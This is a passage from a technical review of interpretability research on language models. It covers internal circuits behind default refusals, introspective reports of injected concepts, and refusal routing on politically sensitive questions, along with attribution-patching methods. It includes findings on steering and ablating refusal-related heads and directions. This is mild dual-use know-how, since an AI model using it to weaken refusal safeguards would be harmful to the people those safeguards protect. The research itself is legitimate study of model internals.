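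The default varies between models of similar accuracy. Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of the questions about later events that it failed to answer correctly. Qwen declined about 37%, and Gemma 2 2B fell in between. On another set of factual questions, Llama declined 62.9% and Qwen 1.7%. Kazei suggests post-training explains the difference. Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse questions that it had been answering confidently but wrongly, while the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such stage. The models also differ in architecture and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

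Claude 3.5 Haiku's behaviour also suggests that the default refusal comes from post-training. The refusal appeared only when the prompt was formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant. Without that format, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Gemma 2 2B fits the default-refusal account less well than Claude does. In Che and Li's main samples, the unedited Gemma model declined only 33% to 37% of questions about unknown entities, so many of its guesses may have a cause other than mistaken suppression of a default refusal.

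These tests cast more doubt on the idea that one feature decides whether a model answers than on the broader idea that a familiarity signal affects the decision. Che and Li's results don't directly refute the circuit in Claude, because Anthropic's interventions changed groups of features in a different model. But those interventions also used unusually high values, so they leave open how much the circuit affects responses to ordinary questions. Researchers could test this by copying the natural values of all the "known answer" features from questions about familiar people into matched questions about unfamiliar ones, and measuring what fraction of the difference in refusals disappears. They could test the role of post-training by training copies of one base model with and without examples of declining to answer, then comparing that fraction between the copies.

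## Gates that decide whether a model reports a change in its own activations

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, "can't answer" features produce a default response unless other features suppress them. Gemma 3 27B seems to contain a similar circuit for questions about its own activations, in which the model answers by default that it detects nothing unusual.

### Asking about an injected concept

The task comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into their activations, added a concept's vector to those activations in some runs, and asked the models whether they detected anything. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported an injected thought before writing any text from which it could have inferred one.

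In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B the same kind of task. For a concept such as bread, they recorded the residual stream $h_c$ at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words. They then added a multiple of the result to the stream while the model answered a question about injected thoughts:

$$v_c = h_c - \bar h_{\text{baseline}}, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha v_c$$

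In the main experiments, the strength $\alpha$ was 4 and the injection entered at layer 37 of 62. The prompt stated that half of the trials would contain an injection. A second language model judged whether each answer reported an injection.

Across 500 concepts, Gemma reported an injection on 38.2% of injected trials and on none of the others. The detection rate ranged from 0% for "Silk" to 100% for "Garlic". The absence of false reports depends on the prompt, which gave each trial a number from 1 to 10. Numbering a trial 30 reliably made the model report a thought about apples.

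Naming an injected concept is less surprising than detecting the injection. A vector for bread can directly raise the score of the word "bread", but it has no obvious connection to the statement that someone has injected a thought.

### How an injection suppresses the default "No"

To find the layers involved, Macar and colleagues replaced the output of each later feed-forward layer with its average from uninjected runs. Replacing layer 45's output had the largest effect, lowering detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. That layer was also the only component whose output significantly raised detection when they copied it from injected runs into uninjected ones. Replacing the output of any single attention layer had little effect.

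They then used transcoder features to describe what the feed-forward layers do, and proposed this circuit:

1. The injection activates many "evidence carrier" features, most of them in the layers just after it. Each carrier becomes more active as the injection grows along the direction it responds to.
2. The carriers' output weights oppose the input weights of certain features in layers 45 to 61, the gates, so the carriers lower the gates' activity.
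3. Without an injection, the gates are active and promote "No".
4. When the carriers suppress the gates enough, the model reports an injected thought.

The 200 gates are the features that most favoured "No" over "Yes" by direct logit attribution. The top one, feature 9959 in layer 45, fires on ordinary text just before an emphatic "no", as in "can't say no".

Many gates have an inverted-V response. They are most active without an injection, and their activity falls whether the researchers add the vector or subtract it. Leaving normalisation aside, a single feature can't compute this shape directly from the injected vector, because its input only rises or only falls as $\alpha$ increases. Two carriers that respond to opposite directions can produce it together. In an invented example, one carrier has activity $\max(0, \alpha)$, the other has $\max(0, -\alpha)$, and both subtract from a gate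 that starts at 4:

$$g = \max\big(0,\; 4 - \max(0,\alpha) - \max(0,-\alpha)\big) = \max(0,\; 4 - |\alpha|)$$

The gate's activity is 4 without an injection and 1 when $\alpha$ is 3 or −3. Normalisation may contribute to the real pattern, since a large vector of either sign shrinks the gate's other inputs.

To test the carriers, the researchers reset them to their uninjected values while leaving the injection in place. For six concepts, this roughly doubled the activity of feature 9959, from about 1,700–2,300 to about 3,800–5,950. Resetting features with little predicted effect on the gate barely changed its activity. Two other gates behaved similarly.

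Individual carriers have weak effects. Some respond to particular subjects, such as geological terms when the concept is granite, and others to general patterns such as interjections. Returning 441,000 carriers to their uninjected values lowered detection from 38.6% to 13.8%, but copying their injected values into uninjected runs raised detection to only about 10.5%. These carriers make up about 7% of the transcoder features in layers 38 to 61. Resetting so many undoes much of what the injection changed, so the drop in detection is weak evidence about any particular carrier.

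Feature 9959 alone doesn't determine which concepts the model detects. The carriers also suppress it for "Monuments", which the model never detected, and its activity correlates only weakly with detection across concepts ($r = -0.228$).

### What "ablating" a gate means here

Macar and colleagues report that ablating the gates lowered detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. This result reads backwards if ablation means setting the gates to zero, because removing features that promote "No" should make the model deny injections less often. Their ablation instead returns each gate to its value from a run without an injection. If $F$ is the gate's current activation, $C$ its uninjected value and $w_{\text{out}}$ its output direction, they add this vector to the layer's output:

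$$\Delta = (C - F)\, w_{\text{out}}$$

Gates are usually most active without an injection, so $C$ is usually larger than $F$, and the edit strengthens the push towards "No" and blocks the report. This is called noising in activation patching. The researchers also did the reverse, copying the gates' values from injected runs into uninjected ones.

| Run | Values of the gate features | Detection rate |
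|---|---|---|
| Injected | unedited | 39.5% |
| Injected | from an uninjected run | 10.1% |
| Uninjected | unedited | 0% |
| Uninjected | from an injected run | 25.1% at most |

Closing the gates removes 74% of the difference between injected and uninjected runs, and opening them produces up to 64% of it. The two published entity features in Gemma 2 2B each accounted for a much smaller share, but that test edited only one feature, while this one edited 200.

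The interaction (noising minus denoising) is only about 4 percentage points, so the gates change the detection rate by similar amounts whether or not the rest of the model is responding to an injection. This is expected for features that directly promote "No", because turning them down removes support for "No" in either kind of run. They are gates in the sense that their state affects whether a report begins, but the experiment provides little evidence that they rescale another component's contribution.

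Closing the gates had less effect on whether the model could name the concept. When the researchers started the model's answer with a statement that it had detected a thought, the model named the right concept 57.7% of the time. With the gates closed, that fell to 46.2%.

### Features that promote "Yes", and the base model

To test whether injections also produce reports by strengthening "Yes", Macar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 200 features that most promoted "Yes". Restoring their uninjected values did not meaningfully change detection, and copying their injected values into uninjected runs produced almost no reports. This test also serves as a control for the gate experiment because it edits the same number of features. In this model, injections seem to produce reports mainly by weakening "No".

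The circuit appears to develop mostly after pretraining. The base version of Gemma reported an injection on about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. The inverted V of feature 9959 was much weaker in this version, and replacing or copying the output of any single layer had no meaningful effect. The feature comparison used transcoders trained on the chat model for both versions, and these may describe the base model less accurately. But the layer experiments, which don't need transcoders, support the same conclusion.

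Checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, show more precisely when this ability appears. After supervised fine-tuning on example answers, the model still couldn't tell injected trials from others. The next stage, direct preference optimisation, trains a model to favour one response over another. After it, false reports fell almost to zero, while some correct ones remained. When the researchers ran similar training but picked the preferred response in each pair at random, the model gained almost no ability to tell the trials apart. These results fit the idea that post-training teaches the default "No" that the gates promote.

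### Gate heads and router heads

Zou and colleagues looked for gates among the attention heads of Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each prompt listed ten labelled tokens. They either added a concept vector at one of these tokens or changed nothing, and the model had to answer with the changed token's label or "none". They read the answer from the logits for the first output token, so they didn't need a judge and the model couldn't use anything it had already written.

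Qwen named the right position on 54.5% of injected trials, Llama on 44.3% and Gemma on 66.0%, averaged over six ways of labelling the tokens. The researchers kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located most accurately in earlier trials, which favours higher scores. On unedited prompts, Qwen correctly answered "none" 89.4% of the time and Gemma 87.8%, but Llama did so only 62.8% of the time, so it made many false reports.

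For each direction of patching, an optimiser jointly chose 32 gate heads in the middle layers. The table shows how often the model named a position, right or wrong, when the researchers replaced these heads' outputs at the end of the prompt.

| Run | Gate heads' outputs | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninjected | unedited | 10.6% | 37.2% | 12.2% |
| Uninjected | from an injected run | 41.8% | 69.3% | 62.6% |
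| Injected | unedited | 62.3% | 74.7% | 76.2% |
| Injected | from an uninjected run | 18.5% | 39.3% | 19.3% |

The 32 heads are 3% to 4% of each model's attention heads. Random sets of 32 heads from the same layers had smaller effects.

To find the heads that determine which position the model names, the researchers patched one head at a time and measured the loss of accuracy. Patching one head in Llama and two in each of the other models caused the largest losses, all in a layer after the gate heads. These "router heads" attend from the end of the prompt to the token just after the injected one. Forcing them to attend to the token after a different candidate made Qwen name that candidate on 63.2% of trials, Llama on 70.0% and Gemma on 36.0%. Gemma still named the original position on 27.6% of trials.

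The gate heads also help explain why the models locate some concepts better than others. Zou and colleagues compared 100 concepts that each model located well with 100 that it located poorly. For the well-located concepts, the main change in the keys that the gate heads read was only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large, but the heads' queries aligned better with that change. As a result, the attention score for the token after the injection rose 1.76 to 5.31 times as much.

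The injection also changes the value vectors that these heads read. Removing the five largest components of each head's response to that change lowered accuracy from 48.3% to 5.1% in Qwen and from 83.7% to 13.5% in Gemma, but only from 69.3% to 57.4% in Llama. The gate heads therefore seem both to carry evidence of the injection to the end of the prompt and to influence whether the model reports it.

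### Crossed patches

If the gate heads control whether the model uses the routers' information, a signal in the routers should have little effect while the gates are closed. Zou and colleagues tested this by taking the outputs of the two groups from different runs. Starting from an uninjected run, the models named a position at these rates:

| Gate heads' outputs | Router heads' outputs | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
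|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninjected | Uninjected | 10.6% | 37.2% | 12.2% |
| Uninjected | Injected | 14.1% | 42.7% | 9.8% |
| Injected | Uninjected | 36.2% | 67.7% | 42.7% |
| Injected | Injected | 50.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% |

In Qwen, the routers' signal adds 14.1 percentage points when the gate heads are on and 3.5 when they are off, an interaction of about 11 points. In Gemma, the signal adds 19.0 points when the heads are on and subtracts 2.4 when they are off, an interaction of about 21. Both results support gating. In Llama, the routers add similar amounts in the two cases (6.0 and 5.5 points), so the effects of the two groups appear to be additive. The uninjected rates come from only 180 prompts per model, so each interaction is uncertain by several points.

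The researchers also started from an injected run and set the gate heads' outputs to their uninjected values and the routers' outputs to values from an injected run. Position reports fell from 62.3% to 23.7% in Qwen, from 74.7% to 46.1% in Llama and from 76.2% to 26.3% in Gemma. Giving both groups their uninjected outputs lowered these rates only a little further, to 16.6%, 38.6% and 20.6%. Closed gates therefore override most of the routers' signal, but the models still make some reports.

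In another crossed patch, the gate heads' outputs came from an injection at one position and the routers' outputs from an injection at another. The models named the routers' position on 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position on 3% to 5%. The search for gate heads may have favoured this result, because the researchers fixed the routers' attention on the correct position while the optimiser selected heads that turn reports on. A head's information about location would therefore have had little effect on whether it was selected.

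### Comparing the two circuits

Macar and colleagues found no single attention head or attention layer that mattered much, while Zou and colleagues found 32 heads that matter together. The results are compatible because replacing one layer at a time can miss an effect that several layers share. The tasks also differ. Zou and colleagues' injection changes one earlier token, so attention has to carry the evidence to the end of the prompt. They did not study how the feed-forward layers process that evidence there, so their models may also have late features that promote "none".

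Zou and colleagues object that transcoder features may not match the model's own computation. The layer-45 result avoids this problem because the experiment replaces the output of the actual layer. But the division of that layer into gates and other features depends on the transcoder, and so does the account of the carriers. The carriers' small effects across hundreds of thousands of features could partly reflect how the transcoders split up a simpler change.

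Searches for attention heads that turn reports on and for heads that turn them off found two overlapping sets rather than a single set of gate heads. The sets share 18 of 32 heads in Qwen and Gemma and 16 in Llama, while random sets from the same layers would share about 5 in Qwen and 8 in the other two. The two sets do seem to have a common core, but the experiments tested each in only one direction, so they don't show that the same heads are both necessary and sufficient for a report.

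### A general shift towards "yes"

An injection might simply make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. This is a serious possibility in Gemma because one of its gates, feature 9959, responds to many kinds of "no", so suppressing it could weaken negative answers in general. The null result for features that promote "Yes" doesn't rule this out.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, treats a general shift toward "Yes" as a confound in yes-or-no detection tasks. One control is to inject the same vectors while asking questions whose correct answer is clearly "no", such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, used this control on small models and attributed the whole increase in the "Yes" logit to such a shift.

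In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) ran 15,000 injected trials in each of Qwen and Llama, using 20 factual questions that the models normally answer with "no". The models rarely switched to "yes", and the injections tended to make "no" more likely. How much injections shift the answers evidently varies between models or set-ups, so we can't assume that a result for Qwen or Llama holds for Gemma.

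Macar and colleagues also took pairs of concepts that Gemma often detected and injected the difference between their vectors, then its exact opposite. In 23.3% of pairs, both injections triggered reports, which could not happen if a vector worked only by pointing towards "yes". This rules out only the simplest kind of bias, because an injection could still weaken "no" in general through gates with an inverted-V response, which react to both signs.

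Asking the model for a position is a better test, because a general preference for "yes" doesn't help it choose the right one of ten. That preference could still make the model name a position instead of answering "none".

The prompt can also determine whether an intervention allows a correct report or causes a false one. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested adding a direction that encourages vision-language models to report injected concepts. With one prompt, this raised the share of trials with such reports from 0% to 80%, and the report was correct in 38.7% of trials. With the standard prompt, it mainly produced false reports, at a rate of 83%.

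### When information is present but unreported

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found signs of a late gate in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model usually denied any injection, but its intermediate layers contained clear signals of detection, and the final layers weakened them. Adding a document that argued AI introspection is possible raised the model's sensitivity to injections from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false reports rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

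A model can also fail to report information when no gate is suppressing it. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) added a vector to OLMo 3 32B's activations on one of nine sentences and asked the model which sentence had changed. Early in pretraining, a simple linear classifier could identify the sentence from the activations 98.3% of the time, but the model's answers were at chance, probably because it had not yet learned to use the information. By the end of base training, before any post-training, the model answered correctly 89.6% of the time. The classifier did better than chance even on a network with random weights, so locating a strong injection may require little more than reading an easily available trace in the activations.

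Half of the injections in that experiment used random directions, so the base model must have located at least 79% of those. In Zou and colleagues' models, random directions produced no more position reports than unedited prompts did. The results may differ because Rubin and colleagues did not offer "none" as an answer, which removes the decision that the gate heads influence. They also changed every token in a sentence instead of a single token.

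Even in Gemma, there are other ways to produce a report besides suppressing the main gate. Macar and colleagues trained a constant vector that, when added to the model's activations, raised detection by 74.7 percentage points on concepts outside its training set, with no false reports. With this vector added, feature 9959 contributed less and features in later layers contributed more. The same vector made the model worse at a related form of self-knowledge. It recognised that someone else had written part of its answer 16.1% of the time, down from 36.3%.

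A model may fail to report an internal state even when it can represent that state clearly. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected a "pain" state that changed a model's behaviour and could still be decoded at the point where the model forms its answer. Only one of their ways of asking produced more reports than matched controls, and the difference was 2.2 percentage points. After training, however, the model could name the state without error.

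## Trigger heads and amplifier heads in refusals

Models can also recognise that a question is sensitive and still differ in how they respond. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) trained linear classifiers on eight models' activations to separate questions that are politically sensitive in China from matched controls, then tested each classifier on a topic left out of its training. Average accuracy at each model's best layer was 94% to 100%. Holding out a topic is essential because the classifiers scored 100% on their training questions even when Frank shuffled the labels.

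Four of these models gave very different answers to sensitive questions in Chinese. Human raters could give an answer more than one label, so the rows may not add up to 100%.

| Model | Held-out accuracy | Accurate | Propaganda | Evasive | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0% | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 93.8% | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 94.8% | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% |
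| Phi-4-mini | 99.0% | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% |

Missing knowledge can't explain all of this. Another model, GLM-Z1-9B, answered all 32 questions accurately in English but refused Chinese questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. So some step, which Frank calls routing, must turn detection into a particular response.

Models similarly separate recognizing a harmful request from refusing it. According to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, steering along one direction makes models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along another tends to produce refusals without changing whether the model treats the instruction as harmful. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that one multilingual model represents harm in much the same direction in English and several Indian languages. That direction is nearly perpendicular to the change that accompanies refusal,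 so the model can detect harm in all of these languages and still refuse more often in some than in others.

### Four measurements in Qwen3-8B

In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank looked for the attention heads involved in routing. The initial search used 24 pairs of questions, and the main tests used 120 pairs on 15 political topics. One pair has a question about what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989 and another about what happened at the Berlin Wall that year.

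**Direct logit attribution** measures what each head writes towards a refusal. For each pair, Frank averaged the unembedding vectors $u_r$ of a set $R$ of refusal tokens and subtracted the vector of $a$, the first meaningful token of the model's answer to the control question:

$$d = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} u_r - u_a$$

A head scores highly if its output points further along $d$ on the sensitive question than on the control. The heads with the largest scores are mostly in layers 28 to 35. As noted earlier, the gate, head L17H17, ranks low (149th on the 24 pairs and 292nd on the 120). The choice of tokens has little effect on its rank, which stayed between 277th and 314th under four related definitions.

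**A directional intervention** changes the part of a head's output that best matches the model's sensitive-minus-control direction. Frank subtracted five times that part, which reversed it and made it four times as large, so the result may lie well outside the head's natural range. Frank then measured how much more likely the control answer became after the sensitive question. Thirteen of the 20 heads with the largest effects were in layers 22 and 23. L22H7 had the largest effect and L17H17 the sixth largest.

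**Interchange** is activation patching in both directions. Let $\ell(p)$ be the average loss per token on the control answer after prompt $p$, with $s$ the sensitive question and $c$ the control. The notation $h \leftarrow c$ means that head $h$ has its activations from the control run. Averaging each difference over the pairs gives

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\ell(s) - \ell(s;\, h \leftarrow c)}{\ell(s) - \ell(c)}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{\ell(c;\, h \leftarrow s) - \ell(c)}{\ell(s) - \ell(c)}$$

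Frank tested the ten heads with the largest directional effects on the 24 pairs. L17H17 had the strongest joint result, with a necessity of 1.13% and a sufficiency of 0.34%. If the control answer had a loss of 3 nats after the sensitive question and 1 nat after the control question, a necessity of 1.13% would mean the swap lowered the loss from 3 to about 2.98 nats. This effect is tiny but unlikely to be chance, because when Frank randomly flipped the signs of the paired effects 10,000 times, the best of the ten heads never matched L17H17's actual joint score.

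**Knockout** tests whether later heads depend on the gate. Frank set L17H17's output to zero and recalculated the direct attribution of six later heads on the 120 pairs:

| Later head | Change in contribution (logits) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| L22H7 | −0.028 | −0.037 to −0.020 |
| L23H2 | −0.020 | −0.027 to −0.012 |
| L22H5 | −0.006 | −0.010 to −0.002 |
| L22H4 | −0.004 | −0.008 to −0.0003 |
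| L23H3 | −0.002 | −0.005 to −0.0002 |
| L22H6 | +0.018 | +0.013 to +0.024 |

The contributions of five heads fell by 5% to 26%. The intervals for two of these drops barely exclude zero, and Frank did not adjust them for testing six heads. The contribution of the sixth head, L22H6, rose and offset about 30% of the combined loss.

In a smaller control experiment on 20 pairs, removing L17H17 weakened the later heads by 10.5% on average. Removing each of ten random heads at similar depths weakened them by 3.9% on average and 7.7% at most. L17H17 has a larger effect than a random head, although the general disturbance from removing any head could account for more than a third of that effect.

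Frank combines these results with the heads' attention patterns into a cascade:

1. By layers 15 and 16, the residual stream contains a signal that the question is sensitive.
2. L17H17 attends to the sensitive words and writes a vector to the stream. On control questions, it attends to ordinary punctuation instead.
3. Heads in layers 22 and 23 strengthen the signal. They attend mainly to formatting and position tokens, so they don't seem to examine the topic again.
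4. Many later components, especially in layers 30 to 35, write most of the signal that reaches the logits.

### What the trigger signature can identify

Frank treats a head that scores high on both necessity and sufficiency as a candidate trigger, and one that scores high on necessity but low on sufficiency as a candidate amplifier. These labels need support from the other measurements. In the invented French model, the carrier C and the amplifier A both pass the two tests. A passes the sufficiency test because copying its activation copies the strengthened signal. The gate G is necessary but not sufficient. A head with this result depends on something else in the model, but it need not be an amplifier.

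Together, these results suggest that L17H17 is a trigger. Its low direct attribution suggests it is not a carrier, and the knockout shows that later heads depend on it. Its necessity is also about three times its sufficiency, so its signal has more effect when the rest of the model is also processing a sensitive question.

The interchange score has another weakness. It measures the likelihood of the control answer, but an answer about the Berlin Wall would be unlikely after a question about Tiananmen Square even in a model that never refused. A head that only carries information about the question's topic could therefore pass both tests. L17H17's attention to the sensitive words is as consistent with this explanation as with Frank's.

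Qwen also refused only 9 of the 120 sensitive questions, eight of them about Tiananmen, so most of the data come from questions that it answered, whether factually, evasively or with a political slant. A more direct test would pair each question that the model refuses with one on the same topic that it answers, and score the same refusal sentence after both.

### Phi, Gemma and nine other models

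Frank applied all four measurements to two smaller models as well:

| | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-mini | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate gate | L17H17 | L13H7 | L13H2 |
| Necessity | 1.1% | 3.4% | 8.4% |
| Later heads that clearly weakened | 5 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 3 |
| Later heads that changed in the opposite direction | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The remaining Phi head showed no clear change. The three that weakened lost 0.15 to 0.26 logits, far more than any head in Qwen did. In both smaller models, the candidate gate also had the largest effect in the directional test, so that test alone would have been enough to identify it.

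In Gemma, Frank also measured two heads that cannot depend on the gate because they are in earlier layers, which provides a useful check on the knockout method. Removing the gate still changed their contributions by −0.0010 and +0.0004 logits, probably because it alters the final normalisation. The two later heads that weakened lost 0.0049 and 0.0097 logits, so normalisation is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

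The evidence from the other nine models, which have 3 to 72 billion parameters, is much weaker. Frank used the first three measurements to search them for candidate heads but did no knockouts. The candidates had necessities of 1.0% to 4.7%. The selection rule added necessity to sufficiency without requiring both to be positive, and the candidate in Llama-3.3-70B had slightly negative sufficiency.

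The candidates in Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-72B can't be trigger heads because they are in the last layer, where there are no later heads to trigger. The choice of prompts can also change which head is the candidate. In Llama-3.2-3B, the candidate was in layer 13 when Frank used 16 prompt pairs and in layer 27 with 120.

### Internal effects and generated refusals

Changing the later heads doesn't necessarily change what the model writes. Phi-4-mini refused all 33 harmful requests in a human-scored comparison group, and 32 of 33 with its gate head ablated. The difference is −3.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −15.3 to +7.7. The test is too small to exclude a modest effect, but it gives no evidence that this head decides whether Phi refuses. In Gemma, intervening on all the selected bands of heads together changed only one of 30 refusals, according to an automated classifier.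 Frank's human-scored experiment did not include Qwen's L17H17.

Removing one head may have too small an internal effect to change the text when a model strongly favours refusing, or other components may compensate for the missing head. Zou and colleagues patched 32 gate heads together, which had a much clearer effect on behaviour.

Frank also checked whether an internal measure of routing could predict Phi's responses. Across 96 responses from several interventions, the change in the residual stream along the sensitive-minus-control direction correlated with refusal at 0.43. After Frank removed the average differences between interventions, the correlation was −0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.38 to 0.22. Most of the interventions produced nearly uniform responses, which limits this test, but the measure can't yet replace reading the model's answers.

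### How much of the gate account survives

The best-supported claim is that a head with little direct effect on the output can influence several later heads. In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) found the same kind of dependence between groups of heads in six models. They compared prompts that differed in one harmful word and selected "detection heads" that shifted their attention to that word. They then swapped only those heads' outputs between runs on the two prompts and measured how strongly "refusal heads" in later layers wrote along a refusal direction.

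In five models, replacing the detection heads' outputs on harmful prompts with their outputs on neutral prompts closed 20% to 35% of the gap between the two kinds of prompt. The reverse replacement, on neutral prompts, produced 39% to 71% of the gap. Llama 3 was an exception, at 0.7% and 18.2%. The larger effect of the reverse replacement suggests that other components can also supply the refusal heads with the signal. The effects in the five models are much larger than L17H17's, but they were measured differently and for groups of heads.

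The evidence that L17H17 is the only gate in Qwen is much weaker. Frank interchanged only ten of the 1,152 heads, so a stronger trigger may exist among the rest. Feed-forward layers also contribute about 23% of the direct signal on the varied set of 120 pairs and about 61% on prompts about a single topic. On another internal measure, swapping the most important feed-forward layers had effects of 5.2 to 8.7, compared with about 2 for L17H17. A whole layer is much larger than a single head, but these results still make it unlikely that all of the routing passes through L17H17.

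Refusal seems to be similarly distributed in OLMo-3-7B. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) traced what attention heads write at the token where the model commits to a response. The leading head accounted for 11.7% of the heads' refusal-specific contribution, the top ten for 45%, and the top 67 for 80%. Feed-forward layers supplied 38% of everything written at that token.

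Frank's ICML 2026 abstract says interchange detects the same gate-and-amplifier pattern in twelve models. A later revision limits the full circuit analysis to three of them and treats the results from the other nine as a screen for candidates. The revision describes L17H17 as a localised trigger within a distributed cascade. "Gate" is a reasonable name in that limited sense, but "switch" would be misleading because no experiment here shows that changing L17H17 alone makes Qwen refuse or answer.

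## How to search a network for candidate units

Interventions are the best test of a unit, but each one takes a separate run of the model. Testing all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B this way would be slow but possible, but there are far more neurons than heads. In Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, a 1,024-token prompt gives 2.7 billion neurons to test, counting each neuron once per token (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*). Researchers therefore screen units with a faster method and intervene only on the ones it ranks highest. Missing a unit is a worse error than a false alarm, which wastes only one test, because a missed unit is never tested.

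### Weights, outputs and paired prompts

Weight-based screens use only the model's parameters to score each unit for one known mechanism. For example, they can score units on logit variance and near-null-space share to find entropy neurons, or on alignment with a head's first-token key to find neurons that switch heads off. They work best when few steps separate the unit from what it affects. They can't show how often a unit fires, and they miss mechanisms that nobody has described in terms of weights.

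A broader screen, such as sorting neurons into enrichment and depletion classes, can also mislead. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) reports many neurons whose gate and input vectors are nearly perpendicular but seem to represent the same concept. Gerstner and Schütze call this "double checking", because the neuron fires strongly only when both signs of the concept are present. A perpendicular gate vector is therefore weak evidence that an unrelated condition controls the neuron.

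Direct logit attribution, which needs one run per prompt, finds carriers and late suppressors. It also found the gates in Gemma's introspection circuit, because those features directly promote "No", but it ranked Frank's gate head low. Ameisen and colleagues found that a score that includes indirect routes through other features predicts the effect of ablation significantly better than direct attribution.

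Researchers can also run the model on matched prompts, such as questions about known and unknown people, and rank units by how much their activations differ. This can find a default-response gate that is inactive on the prompt they want to explain, as long as it is active on the other prompt. But a unit can respond to the difference without affecting the answer, as the layer-22 feature that detected invented entities in Gemma did. This method also misses any unit whose activation is the same on both prompts.

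### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates the effect of activation patching without running each patch. If $Y$ is the output measure and $n$ is a unit's activation, the estimate is

$$\hat I(n) = (n_{\text{patched}} - n_{\text{original}})^{\top}\, \frac{\partial Y}{\partial n}\bigg|_{n = n_{\text{original}}}$$

The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when the activation moves slightly from its original value. Multiplying this rate by the full change in activation estimates the effect of patching the unit, assuming the rate stays constant up to the patched value. Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every unit on a pair of prompts.

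The assumption fails badly for some gates. In the invented French model, suppose G's activation $n$ is 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off, and the later head C gives the French question a share $\sigma(12n - 6)$ of its attention. Leaving aside G's small direct effect, the gap between "oui" and "yes" is

$$Y = 4\,\sigma(12n - 6)$$

With G on, C gives the question 99.75% of its attention and the gap is 3.99. With G off, the attention falls to 0.25% and the gap to 0.01, so the true effect of patching G from on to off is −3.98. But the softmax is saturated when G is on, so a small change in $n$ hardly moves the attention. The gradient there is $4 \times 12 \times 0.9975 \times 0.0025 \approx 0.12$, so attribution patching gives −0.12, about 3% of the true effect.

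Several corrections would help in this example:

| Method | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Activation patching (the true effect) | −3.98 |
| Attribution patching | −0.12 |
| Recomputed softmax, for C's query | −3.98 |
| Average gradient at five points between on and off | −4.02 |
| One second-order step | −0.83 |
| Five second-order steps | −3.96 |

When the unit is a query or key, Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for what comes after them. This correction would put C's query near the top of the list, but G, the neuron that changes the query, would keep its low score. A researcher would still have to trace what controls the query.

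Averaging the gradient along a path, a method called integrated gradients, also works for units further upstream. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) found it much more resistant to saturation than multiplying the input by a single gradient. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) used it to score connections between components, and found circuits that reproduced the model's behaviour more faithfully. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes the path in this version as running between the two prompts' input embeddings, so one set of gradients serves all connections. Using a separate path for each head is much slower, and Zhang and Wang (2026) estimate in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that it takes about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion parameters or more.

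Their own correction adds a second-order term, $\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$, where $\delta$ is the change in activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure. Splitting the change into several steps makes the correction more accurate. On the name task in GPT-2 small, the average error for the five most important heads fell from 18.1% of the range of true effects to 12.0% with one step and 3.0% with five steps. On factual questions in Llama 3.1 8B, five steps lowered the error only from 53.2% to 48.7%.

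Zhang and Wang also flag unreliable scores by dividing the size of the second-order term by the size of the original estimate. For G this ratio is about 6, far above their suggested threshold of 0.3. In Pythia 410M, the threshold flagged 40% of components, including 89% of those with errors above 50%, but only about a third of the flagged components had errors that large. In GPT-2 small, it flagged L4H11, a head that detects repeated names. The head's true effect ranked 7th, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. The correction moved it up to 12th.

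A unit can also get a low score because its direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If the direct effect is +3 and the indirect effect is −2.5, the total is 0.5, but overstating the indirect effect by 20% gives an estimate of zero. Kramár and colleagues recompute the scores with the gradient blocked at one layer at a time, which breaks the cancellation when the blocked layer is on the indirect route. They then average the absolute values of these scores.

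Attribution patching can also overestimate effects. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), attribution scores for connections explained only 27% of the variation in true patching effects and were typically about twice as large. Plain attribution patching fails completely if the output measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original run. This divergence is at its minimum in the original run, so its gradient there is zero and every unit gets a score of zero.

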